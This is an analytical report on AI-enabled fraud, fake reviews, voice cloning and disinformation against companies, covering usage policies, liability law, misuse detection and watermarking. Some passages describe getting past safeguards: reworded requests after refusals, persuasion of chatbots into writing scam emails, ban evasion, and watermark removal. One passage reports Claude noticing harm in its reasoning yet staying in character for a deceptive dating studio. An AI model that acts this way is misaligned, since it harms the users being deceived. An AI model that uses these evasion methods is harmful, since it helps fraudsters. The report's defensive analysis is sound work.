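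The claim that AI disinformation attacks on companies rose 70% has no clear source. No public body counts such attacks, so there is no official baseline. A monitoring firm that identified 10 campaigns one year and 17 the next could truthfully report a 70% rise, even if it found more only because it had taken on more clients. The figure isn't usable without a named source, the two dates being compared and a definition of an attack.

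### A quarter of executives

The most quoted survey also comes from Deloitte, which polled more than a thousand executives during a webcast on generative AI and trust in May 2024. About 26% said their organisation had experienced at least one deepfake incident targeting financial and accounting data in the previous 12 months.

The wording includes attempts that failed and cases where nobody confirmed the use of a deepfake. People who choose to watch a webcast on this subject are also more likely to have had such an experience, and several may have worked for the same company. A random sample of a thousand would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but no such margin applies to a self-selected audience.

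Other surveys have produced very different results. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025, and 62% said their organisation had experienced a deepfake attack in the past year. The survey also covered attacks on automated systems, such as voice recognition, and its respondents were staff whose job is to notice such attacks.

The United States has roughly 20,000 companies with 500 or more employees. If 26% of them had a deepfake incident in a year, that would be about 5,200 companies, compared with 135 complaints to the FBI. Both numbers could be accurate, because most attempts fail and a company that hangs up on a strange caller has little reason to file a complaint. The survey may give some idea of how often executives believe they are targets, but it can't be used to estimate losses.

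### The four schemes compared

Executive impersonation is the only scheme for which official data allow a rough estimate of the annual cost. In Britain, CEO scams made up 12% of the combined losses from CEO and invoice scams in 2025 and 22% in 2024. If the same shares applied to American business email compromise, executive impersonation of every kind would have cost about $360 million to $660 million in 2025. The shares may differ between the two countries, so this is a guess at the order of magnitude.

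| Scheme | Documented cases involving AI | Best estimate of scale | Quality of the evidence | Is AI's share known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market manipulation | The Touchstone bid, where the forger admitted it; AI suspected in the Pentagon image | None | Good on single cases, absent on the total | No |
| Fake reviews | Reviews containing a chatbot's stock apology; many others suspected | About 3% of reviews AI-written in two samples, an unknown part of them fake | Weak, because both samples come from firms that sell detection | Only roughly, and for AI-written reviews, not fake ones |
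| Executive impersonation | Arup is the best established; AI alleged or suspected in about ten others | $360 million to $660 million a year in the US, with or without AI | Good on total fraud, poor on AI | No; the FBI's label gives 1% of business email compromise losses, which is probably too low |
| Narrative attack | The delivery-app hoax, the data-centre posts and several Chinese police cases | None | Good on some single campaigns, absent on the total | No |

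A small change to complaint forms could improve the last column. A form that mentions AI could also ask why the victim thinks AI was used, and offer a few answers, such as a recording that an expert has examined, a flaw the victim noticed or a guess. The FBI could then publish a separate count for each answer. Hong Kong's police could do the same for the cases they now leave out.

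## What do AI companies' rules say about these schemes?

Companies that run AI models can see misuse that no victim reports. Each sets a usage policy, which governs what customers may do with its models. The policies of five large developers all prohibit fraud and impersonation. They differ on fake reviews and covert campaigns, and none has a clause on spreading false stories to move a share price. In the hardest cases, the wording matters less than what the customer intended and later did with the text.

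### What the policies prohibit

Most of the companies' current policies date from 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) of ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, dates from 9 October. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, dates from 14 August. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since 17 December 2024. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers open-weight models released in April 2025.

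The table shows which clause would cover each scheme. "Not named" marks a gap that only a general clause fills.

| Policy | Market manipulation | Fake reviews | Executive impersonation | Narrative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not named; fraud, deceit | Not named; deceit | Impersonation; confusing use of a voice without consent | Not named; deceit, defamation |
| Anthropic | Not named; fraudulent schemes, misleading information about an entity | Named | Impersonation, social engineering | Named: astroturfing, hidden sponsors, networks of fake outlets |
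| Google | Not named; fraud | Not named; deceptive actions | Impersonation in order to deceive | Not named; deceptive actions |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not named; fraud, disinformation | Named | Impersonation without consent | Disinformation, defamation, false engagement |
| SpaceXSI | Unlawful trading in securities; fraud | Not named; forged endorsements | Deceptive impersonation | Fake accounts, defamation |

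SpaceXSI's rules come closest to mentioning market manipulation, but the clause covers using the service to buy or sell securities unlawfully. A manipulator who had Grok write a false story and traded through an ordinary broker would break the fraud clause instead. This gap probably has little effect on whether a company can close an account, since manipulating a share price is illegal almost everywhere. A specific clause would still help honest users, for example by making clear whether a critic should disclose a short position.

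OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, the company's guidance for a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites, lists false reviews and testimonials as a form of deception for financial gain. OpenAI's general policy does not mention fake reviews. The Llama 4 clause covers fake reviews and "other means of fake online engagement", according to the full text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences.

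Anthropic has the most detailed rules on narrative attacks. They prohibit publishing through outlets that falsely appear independent, and planting material so that search engines and AI systems will repeat it. They also prohibit building or selling tools for such campaigns, so they would apply to a contractor as well as its client. Google's clauses on misleading claims concern government, health practices and false expertise, so a smear against a company falls under "other deceptive actions".

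ElevenLabs counts even a failed attempt to break its rules as a violation. A criminal who used its software for a call like the one to Ferrari would therefore have broken the rules, even though nobody paid. The company also has a form for people who believe someone has used their voice without consent.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a short seller asks a chatbot to turn notes on a company's accounts into a critical report. This is ordinary work if the seller believes the accusations and has grounds for them, and fraud if the seller made them up, but the notes, the request and the draft could be identical in both cases. Like other outsiders, the AI company can't inspect the target's books to check the accusations. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on misleading information about an entity would also cover an honest mistake. Its ban on intentionally concealing who sponsored a message is easier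 to apply, for example to a report that a fund with a short position has secretly paid for. But an author usually discloses the sponsor at publication, after the chatbot has finished its part.

Several clauses could prohibit helping a customer write an honest complaint, even though none of these companies wants to stop that. Anthropic prohibits circumventing the terms of other platforms, and Yelp wants reviewers to write their own text, so using Anthropic's model to write a Yelp review could break the rule. Anthropic also prohibits submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", which seems to be aimed at students. The Llama 4 policy prohibits presenting the model's output as human-written, though only under a heading about intentionally deceiving others. An honest customer could also post a partly false review if the model invents details. For example, the customer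 might write that the food was cold, and the model might add that the waiter was rude, which the customer may not notice before posting.

Public relations firms routinely write in other people's names, and a chief executive who approves a ghostwritten post has adopted its opinions. But a firm deceives readers if it writes 50 posts for people who have never used the product, or pays customers to sign praise without disclosing the payment, as Samsung's contractor did in Taiwan. A request for 50 posts in 50 voices could be for either kind of work, since real customers might choose from the drafts or the firm might post them under invented names. The difference depends on whether each signer exists, agrees with the text and discloses any payment, all of which the firm settles after it has the drafts. OpenAI also prohibits lobbying, so if the posts are letters to legislators, the firm may break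 the rules even when every signer is sincere.

Asking for a letter template is the most innocent of the four requests. A bank trainee or a novelist might want to know how a proof-of-funds letter usually reads. Christopher Woolcott wanted templates for his forged Touchstone bid. Anthropic prohibits falsified financial records and SpaceXSI prohibits forging documents and signatures, but a blank template is neither a falsified record nor a forgery. Woolcott's became a forgery when he put a real bank's name and a false balance on it. A request that included the real bank's name, the invented sum and a fictitious signatory would be much more suspicious, though the user might still be preparing a fraud-awareness course.

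For these reasons most of the clauses prohibit a use, not a type of text. OpenAI once restricted types of product more heavily. The change log in its policy shows that in February 2021 it spelled out that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, and until November 2022 developers had to register their applications. In October 2022 it moved to what it called an outcomes-based approach. This allows far more honest work, but the company has to find dishonest work by monitoring accounts. When ElevenLabs reviews possible violations, it considers the purpose of the content and the surrounding circumstances. A reviewer who can see 200 requests from one account can judge their purpose much better than software that has to answer a single request.

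### What a licence can require

Open-weight models usually come with a licence, which can include a usage policy. Anyone who uses Llama 4 agrees to Meta's policy, which has the same clauses on fraud, impersonation and fake reviews as the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and sue.

But Meta can't monitor downloaded copies, and ending a licence doesn't delete them. Many developers say they use human feedback in training partly to make policy-breaking outputs less likely, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). However, someone who has the model's weights can weaken that effect with further training.

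Meta has much more control over models that it runs itself. Developers send requests to Meta's models through its Model API, whose terms allow the company to keep customers' content and examine it for violations, as ConductAtlas recorded in August 2026. Google combines automated systems with human review for its hosted products, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

Many open-weight models come with no rules against these schemes. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and neither licence mentions fraud. This is partly because the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source doesn't allow restrictions on what people use the software for. OpenAI also released its open-weight gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, with a short policy in which it asks users to obey the law.

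Restrictions on use work best against identifiable businesses. A start-up that sells fake reviews written with Llama has customers, bank accounts and perhaps investors, so a letter from Meta's lawyers could shut it down. A gang that clones voices on its own computers has already accepted the risk of prison, so the threat of a breach-of-contract claim won't deter it.

### The Rytr case

The FTC's 2024 case against the maker of the writing tool Rytr concerned a template that produced reviews and testimonials. According to the complaint, a subscriber could enter a few words and receive a review full of specific details the subscriber had not supplied. The FTC reasoned that such a review would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted it, and it saw hardly any legitimate use for the feature.

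The agency charged that Rytr had given others the means to deceive shoppers and that offering the feature was an unfair practice. US law counts a practice as unfair only if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The commissioners approved the case three to two. The dissenters, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected that a draft harms nobody until someone posts it, and that the agency had inferred the harm without showing that subscribers had posted false reviews. They also thought honest customers could use the feature for a first draft. Without admitting wrongdoing, Rytr accepted a settlement order that barred it from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

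The Rytr order lasted about a year. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, set the order aside because it found that the order imposed such a burden and that the complaint was defective.

The invented details were the strongest part of the case, because a customer with a real experience doesn't need them. But it would have been hard to base a general rule on them, since any chatbot will add details to a request that has few if the user lets it.

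### Marks on synthetic content

European law requires more of toolmakers, but it regulates how AI output is labelled, not what customers write. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

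The Act exempts software that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in. A chatbot that corrects the grammar of a complaint could be exempt, but one that writes a review from three words would not. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50, although users who control the software may be able to remove the marking.

Businesses that use AI also have a duty to disclose deepfakes and to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. The labelling duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a short seller who checks and signs an AI-drafted report would normally be exempt. Neither duty applies to people using AI privately rather than professionally.

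Criminals won't label their fakes, so the useful marks are the ones that toolmakers add. Google's watermark helped to expose the forged Uber Eats badge because a journalist tested the picture. An employee who answers a fake phone call has no file to test, and a mark in cloned speech might not survive the compression on the line. California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators postponed to August 2026, requires hidden marks in images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users. It doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to written reviews.

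### Laws on voices

Laws against misusing a voice mostly target whoever misuses it. Since October 2025, Italy has imposed one to five years in prison on people who harm someone by distributing deceptive AI-made images, video or voices of them without their consent.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, also allows claims against anyone who supplies software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A general cloning service would argue that most of its customers clone their own voices or have permission. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that senators reintroduced in 2025, similarly focuses on products designed mainly to make unauthorised copies. Neither would easily apply to a company whose ordinary product a criminal has misused.

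### Should the toolmaker pay?

People who want toolmakers to be liable argue that a company offering to copy any voice from a few seconds of audio can foresee that somebody will copy a chief executive's to commit fraud. They also argue that the company can prevent the fraud more cheaply than anyone else, because one reliable consent check would protect every firm that a criminal might call. The caller is often abroad and the money gone, so the victim usually bears the loss unless the toolmaker has to pay. In 2024 the FTC considered a similar rule for suppliers who knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use their products for illegal impersonation. The agency left it out of the final rule on impersonating businesses and government, and proposed it again separately.

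The opposing view is that fraud is a person's decision, and that a chatbot is no more responsible for a forged letter than a word processor is. AI companies facing liability would refuse more requests, including those from honest short sellers and customers. Companies that release open-weight models could not limit their liability by monitoring use, so they might stop releasing them. AI companies' contracts reflect this view. Under Meta's Model API terms, developers who use the API are responsible for their outputs, their users' compliance and any labels the law requires.

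American courts have tended to ask what the supplier knew. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering their ordinary services to everyone, including the terrorist group's supporters. In securities cases, the SEC can pursue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a fraudster substantial assistance, though investors can't sue such helpers under Rule 10b-5. A chatbot maker with hundreds of millions of users will rarely know about one forged letter. Its legal position would be much weaker if it had kept serving a customer it had already identified as a fraudster, or had advertised its voices as a way to fool a finance department.

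Knowledge is a sensible test of liability for general-purpose tools, but it gives companies an incentive not to look for misuse. A duty to take reasonable precautions, such as checking consent before cloning a voice, would remove that incentive without making companies liable for every fraud. The case against Rytr was harder because the FTC objected to one feature and didn't need to show that the company knew of any particular fake.

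The EU has mostly left the question to national law. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability. New product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate only individuals, for injury, damaged property or lost data. A company tricked into wiring money by a clone of an executive's voice could not use them against the maker of the voice software.

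## How do AI companies detect this misuse, and how much do they stop?

AI companies enforce their usage policies mainly by closing accounts, and they have shut down some large operations this way. Nobody has measured what share of the misuse they catch. They publish only selected cases, and very few of those involve attacks on companies.

### From refusal to ban

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but users can reword a refused request or go ahead without the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a customer who was using Claude, the company's model, to build a system for manipulating elections. Claude refused several requests, but the customer negotiated blander wording and continued. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert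 campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

In September 2025 Reuters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, published a test in which they asked six leading chatbots for scam emails aimed at older people. Some refused at first but complied after mild persuasion. The testers sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked a link. Newer models may be harder to persuade.

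A second safeguard is automatic classifiers, which score requests and answers for signs of misuse and can block an exchange or flag the account. Google uses them for its Gemini models, along with protections inside the model. Classifiers work best when the forbidden content is distinctive. Anthropic found that its classifier reliably blocked requests about making viruses more dangerous. Fraud is harder to catch because it consists mostly of ordinary sentences. The scammers who ran a group of fake law firms used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their victims, and a translation request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know who is asking. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour, not isolated exchanges.

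A company often has to connect several accounts before it can see a pattern. One person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but used a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 picture descriptions. Repeated patterns like this can link accounts that share no name or address. Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to a single organisation so that it can close them all at once.

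Human investigators then read the conversations and look for the output online. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-written social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere, some of them credited to the wrong people. ChatGPT had written only the promotional posts, but these led OpenAI to the rest of the campaign. Outsiders could check part of this account because the website was public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers named on the site said the institute had falsely claimed ties to them, while the institute rejected OpenAI's accusations.

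The usual penalty is a ban, which closes the account but may not stop its owner. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a service that resold access to Claude to virus researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. The operator returned within days and was using new identities within weeks. The service also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a similar case. A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in 2024, apparently the work of a marketing company, returned the next year and was also making videos with other companies' AI tools. Anthropic now makes some suspicious users prove their identity and bans those who don't.

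Companies can make it harder for banned users to return by sharing indicators, such as web domains and account names. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) recommends sharing them with hosting firms and social networks as well as other AI developers. AI developers also receive tips. WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to a Cambodian scam network, and OpenAI told Anthropic about a Kenyan user who had reappeared after a ban. Anthropic then found that user on Claude.

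### Influence for sale

The customer whose requests Claude refused was linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. It sold access to a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics and presented it as a defence against disinformation. The platform had about 1,000 fake accounts on X, an invented news site called Malaysia Pulse, and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its operators used Claude to write software that ran the accounts and counted their views and likes. They also produced dossiers accusing an opposition politician and civil-society groups of misconduct, but Claude's research found no support for these accusations.

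One request in support of Malaysia's prime minister was for a million artificial views on his account, or 1,000 from each of 1,000 fake accounts. Those views don't show how many voters saw the posts. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had reached real communities and put it in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. It identified the user's account through its own monitoring and closed it.

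Anthropic also traced about 70 invented news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network had 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 others that commented on the articles. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of journalists who didn't exist. Claude wrote some of them from scratch and rewrote real news stories for others, sometimes giving one story opposite political slants for different audiences. A shared hosting set-up linked the sites, as did nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda that they published within three minutes on 11 September 2025. Most of the network's articles attracted little visible interest.

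The agency changed political sides, apparently according to who was paying, so a company wanting to smear a competitor could presumably have hired it too. Anthropic found no such customer. The Kenyan user had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 that looked like the spontaneous views of ordinary people, and used the same template to promote retail brands. In one case Claude turned an advertisement into supposedly independent tweets, with a link in every fifth one. This was hidden advertising like that of Samsung's contractor in Taiwan, though Anthropic reports no attacks on the brands' competitors.

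### Lawyers, lovers and gamblers

The fake law firms targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. OpenAI found at least six of these firms. Their invented lawyers promised to recover the victims' losses, then asked for upfront fees, including a 15% "service fee". The scammers also impersonated real lawyers, and one website imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They used ChatGPT to make a fake bar association card and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help. Secrecy served the same purpose in the scheme described in the New York indictment, but these victims were individuals.

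OpenAI believes the scammers were probably in Cambodia and may have taken thousands of dollars from each of several victims, but it could not verify this. The FBI had warned the public about the scheme in August 2025, six months before OpenAI published its findings, and at least one law firm had also issued a warning. OpenAI closed the accounts and showed how the scammers used ChatGPT.

A second Cambodian network ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. Its social media advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers using ChatGPT then persuaded the men to pay for a series of "missions". In their reports, staff estimated how much they could take from each man in a last payment, which they called the "kill". OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, and that the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded.

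OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the network that WhatsApp reported. The network combined romance, investment, gambling and police impersonation scams, and used ChatGPT to produce images of forged passports, legal notices and confirmations of share purchases. Some of the conversations mentioned debts, detention and escape, so some scammers may have been victims of trafficking.

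The scams and fraud section of Anthropic's 2026 report covers a single case, a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, an average of at most about 94 each. The studio advertised the service as entirely human and hired real people for video calls. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Refusals therefore did almost nothing to stop the scheme, and Anthropic had to find the studio by other means.

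### How few cases involve companies

| Published case | Role of companies |
|---|---|
| Istanbul platform | A company sold the service; politicians and civil-society groups were targets |
| French news sites | An advertising agency ran them; the content was political |
| Kenyan posts | The user also promoted retail brands |
| Fake law firms | Scammers impersonated real lawyers and firms |
| Cambodian scams | Individuals were the victims |
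| Dating apps | A company deceived its own users |
| False claims of a ChatGPT data leak | OpenAI itself was the target |

None of Anthropic's nine influence cases was an attack on a company's reputation. Even OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), a case about fake-review jobs, concerned people whom scammers tricked into paying fees for non-existent work, not businesses targeted by false reviews.

Google and Microsoft add little on this subject. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from May, is mainly about hacking. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports that the company stopped $4 billion in fraud attempts in the year to April 2025, but this covers fraud of every kind, with or without AI. Microsoft also blocked about 1.6 million bot attempts per hour to open accounts, or about 14 billion a year. That is more than the number of people on Earth, so the figure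 mostly reflects how easily software can repeat an attempt.

Corporate cases may be common even though AI companies report few of them. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". A restaurant owner who asks for 20 bad reviews of a competitor wouldn't qualify, so Anthropic could have banned hundreds of such people without mentioning them. Smears can also be hard to detect because they look much like marketing copy. Someone impersonating a chief executive may need a chatbot for only a few emails, which leaves much less to detect than weeks of work on a fake news network. AI companies also have reason to prefer stories about foreign governments, which interest journalists and politicians more than disputes between small businesses.

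### How much gets through?

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and publicly reported more than 40 networks, about two a month, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many networks OpenAI missed.

AI companies could jointly estimate how many networks misuse their models, using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one company finds 40 scam networks in a year, another finds 30, and six networks are on both lists. The second company found six of the first company's 40, or 15%. If its 30 networks are also 15% of all networks, the total is 200. Together the two companies found 64 of them, about a third. The method assumes that every network uses both companies' models and that the companies search independently. Shared tips break the second assumption, because they put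 more networks on both lists and make the estimated total too low. A rough estimate would still be more informative than a count of bans, but no company appears to have published such an estimate.

A ban may also remove only a small part of an operation. In October 2026 OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating to the Russians behind the sham research centre in Latin America, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Most of the activity OpenAI saw was the Russians using ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Closing their accounts slowed this reporting, but the centre kept its staff and contacts. An Iranian operation in the same report had placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names, and a ban doesn't withdraw articles that news outlets have already published.

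AI companies also cannot monitor models that run on someone else's computers. A consultant used Claude to help build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, and the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic closed the consultant's account and acknowledged that this would not affect the system. A fake-review supplier could also use local models, and might find that cheaper than replacing banned accounts.

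AI companies say they can catch operations earlier than anyone else. An AI company may see a campaign's plans and drafts, while a social network usually sees the campaign after its posts appear. Anthropic says it disrupted several operations before they had built an audience. Early detection is an advantage, but most covert campaigns never find an audience anyway, so bans deserve only some of the credit.

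OpenAI's other reply is that its model does more to stop fraud than to help it, a claim repeated in the headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. Counting uses is a poor way to compare benefit with harm, because one request can give a scammer a message to send to 10,000 people. The estimate also depends on recognising scammers' requests, which look innocent.

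### Can anyone clone anyone's voice?

Unlike chatbot makers, voice-cloning companies can ask whether the speaker agreed to be cloned. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Four let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio, with no check beyond asking customers to confirm that they had the right to use it. The other two asked for a new recording of the speaker, which made misuse harder, but the researchers got past this check at one of them. Four of the six companies asked for no more than a name or an email address to open an account.

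An executive's earnings call is public audio, so on this evidence most of the products would have accepted it. The test was small, and companies can change their checks quickly. But two companies selling similar products had stronger checks, which shows that the weak ones were a choice.

In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make six voice-cloning products produce five false statements in the voice of each of eight politicians. It obtained convincing audio in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%. The best of the six blocked the voices of some well-known American and British politicians. Blocking a list of famous voices wouldn't protect the finance director of a medium-sized company, but a consent check would.

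Even if every commercial service had a strong check, people could still download voice models. The checks would mostly stop criminals without technical skill, which is worthwhile because they could not attempt the fraud without convenient products. Services that verify customers' identities would also have records to give the police.

### Marks of origin

Detectors can only estimate whether a model made something, unless the software that made it added a mark of origin and the mark is still there.

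One approach is signed metadata, a record that travels with a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Software that follows the standard records which tool made the file and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature against the maker's public certificate.

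Forgers can't alter this record unnoticed, but they can easily remove it. Screenshots don't copy it, and many websites strip it out. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with signed metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and they had to open the description to see it. Woolcott's forged Touchstone letters would have lost any metadata when he printed them.

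Watermarks are harder to lose because they are part of the content. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to pixels or sound that its software can recognise later. In text, a watermark has to influence the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published one such method in 2023. Before each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the model favours green words. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count them. A person who doesn't know the key will use about half green words, so for a text of *T* words with *g* green ones,

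*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose the model chooses green words 64% of the time:

| Text | Green words | *z* | Human texts that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word report | 128 | 4.0 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 50-word review | 32 | 2.0 | About 1 in 30 |

The method could therefore identify a long forged report but would wrongly flag far too many honest reviewers. Paraphrasing also weakens it, because each replacement word is as likely to be red as green.

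In tests of other watermarks, ordinary copying did less damage than deliberate removal. Google says SynthID survives cropping, filters and compression. But in 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo showed that software could remove image watermarks more than half the time without information about how they worked. The same year, Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of interference, and none survived all of them. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a picture or recording is genuine.

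A watermark doesn't prove that the content is false. Google also adds SynthID to some photographs edited with its AI tools. A worker might use one of these tools to brighten a genuine photograph of a safety hazard, and the employer could then point to the watermark and call the picture AI-generated. The forged Uber Eats badge was easier to judge because Casey Newton had other reasons to doubt the source.

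Companies can protect themselves by adding signed metadata to their own videos and announcements. An investor who received a clip of a chief executive resigning could then check whether the company had signed it. This would help only if investors expected a signature and checked for it before trading. They may have little time to check, since the false Pentagon image moved the market within four minutes.
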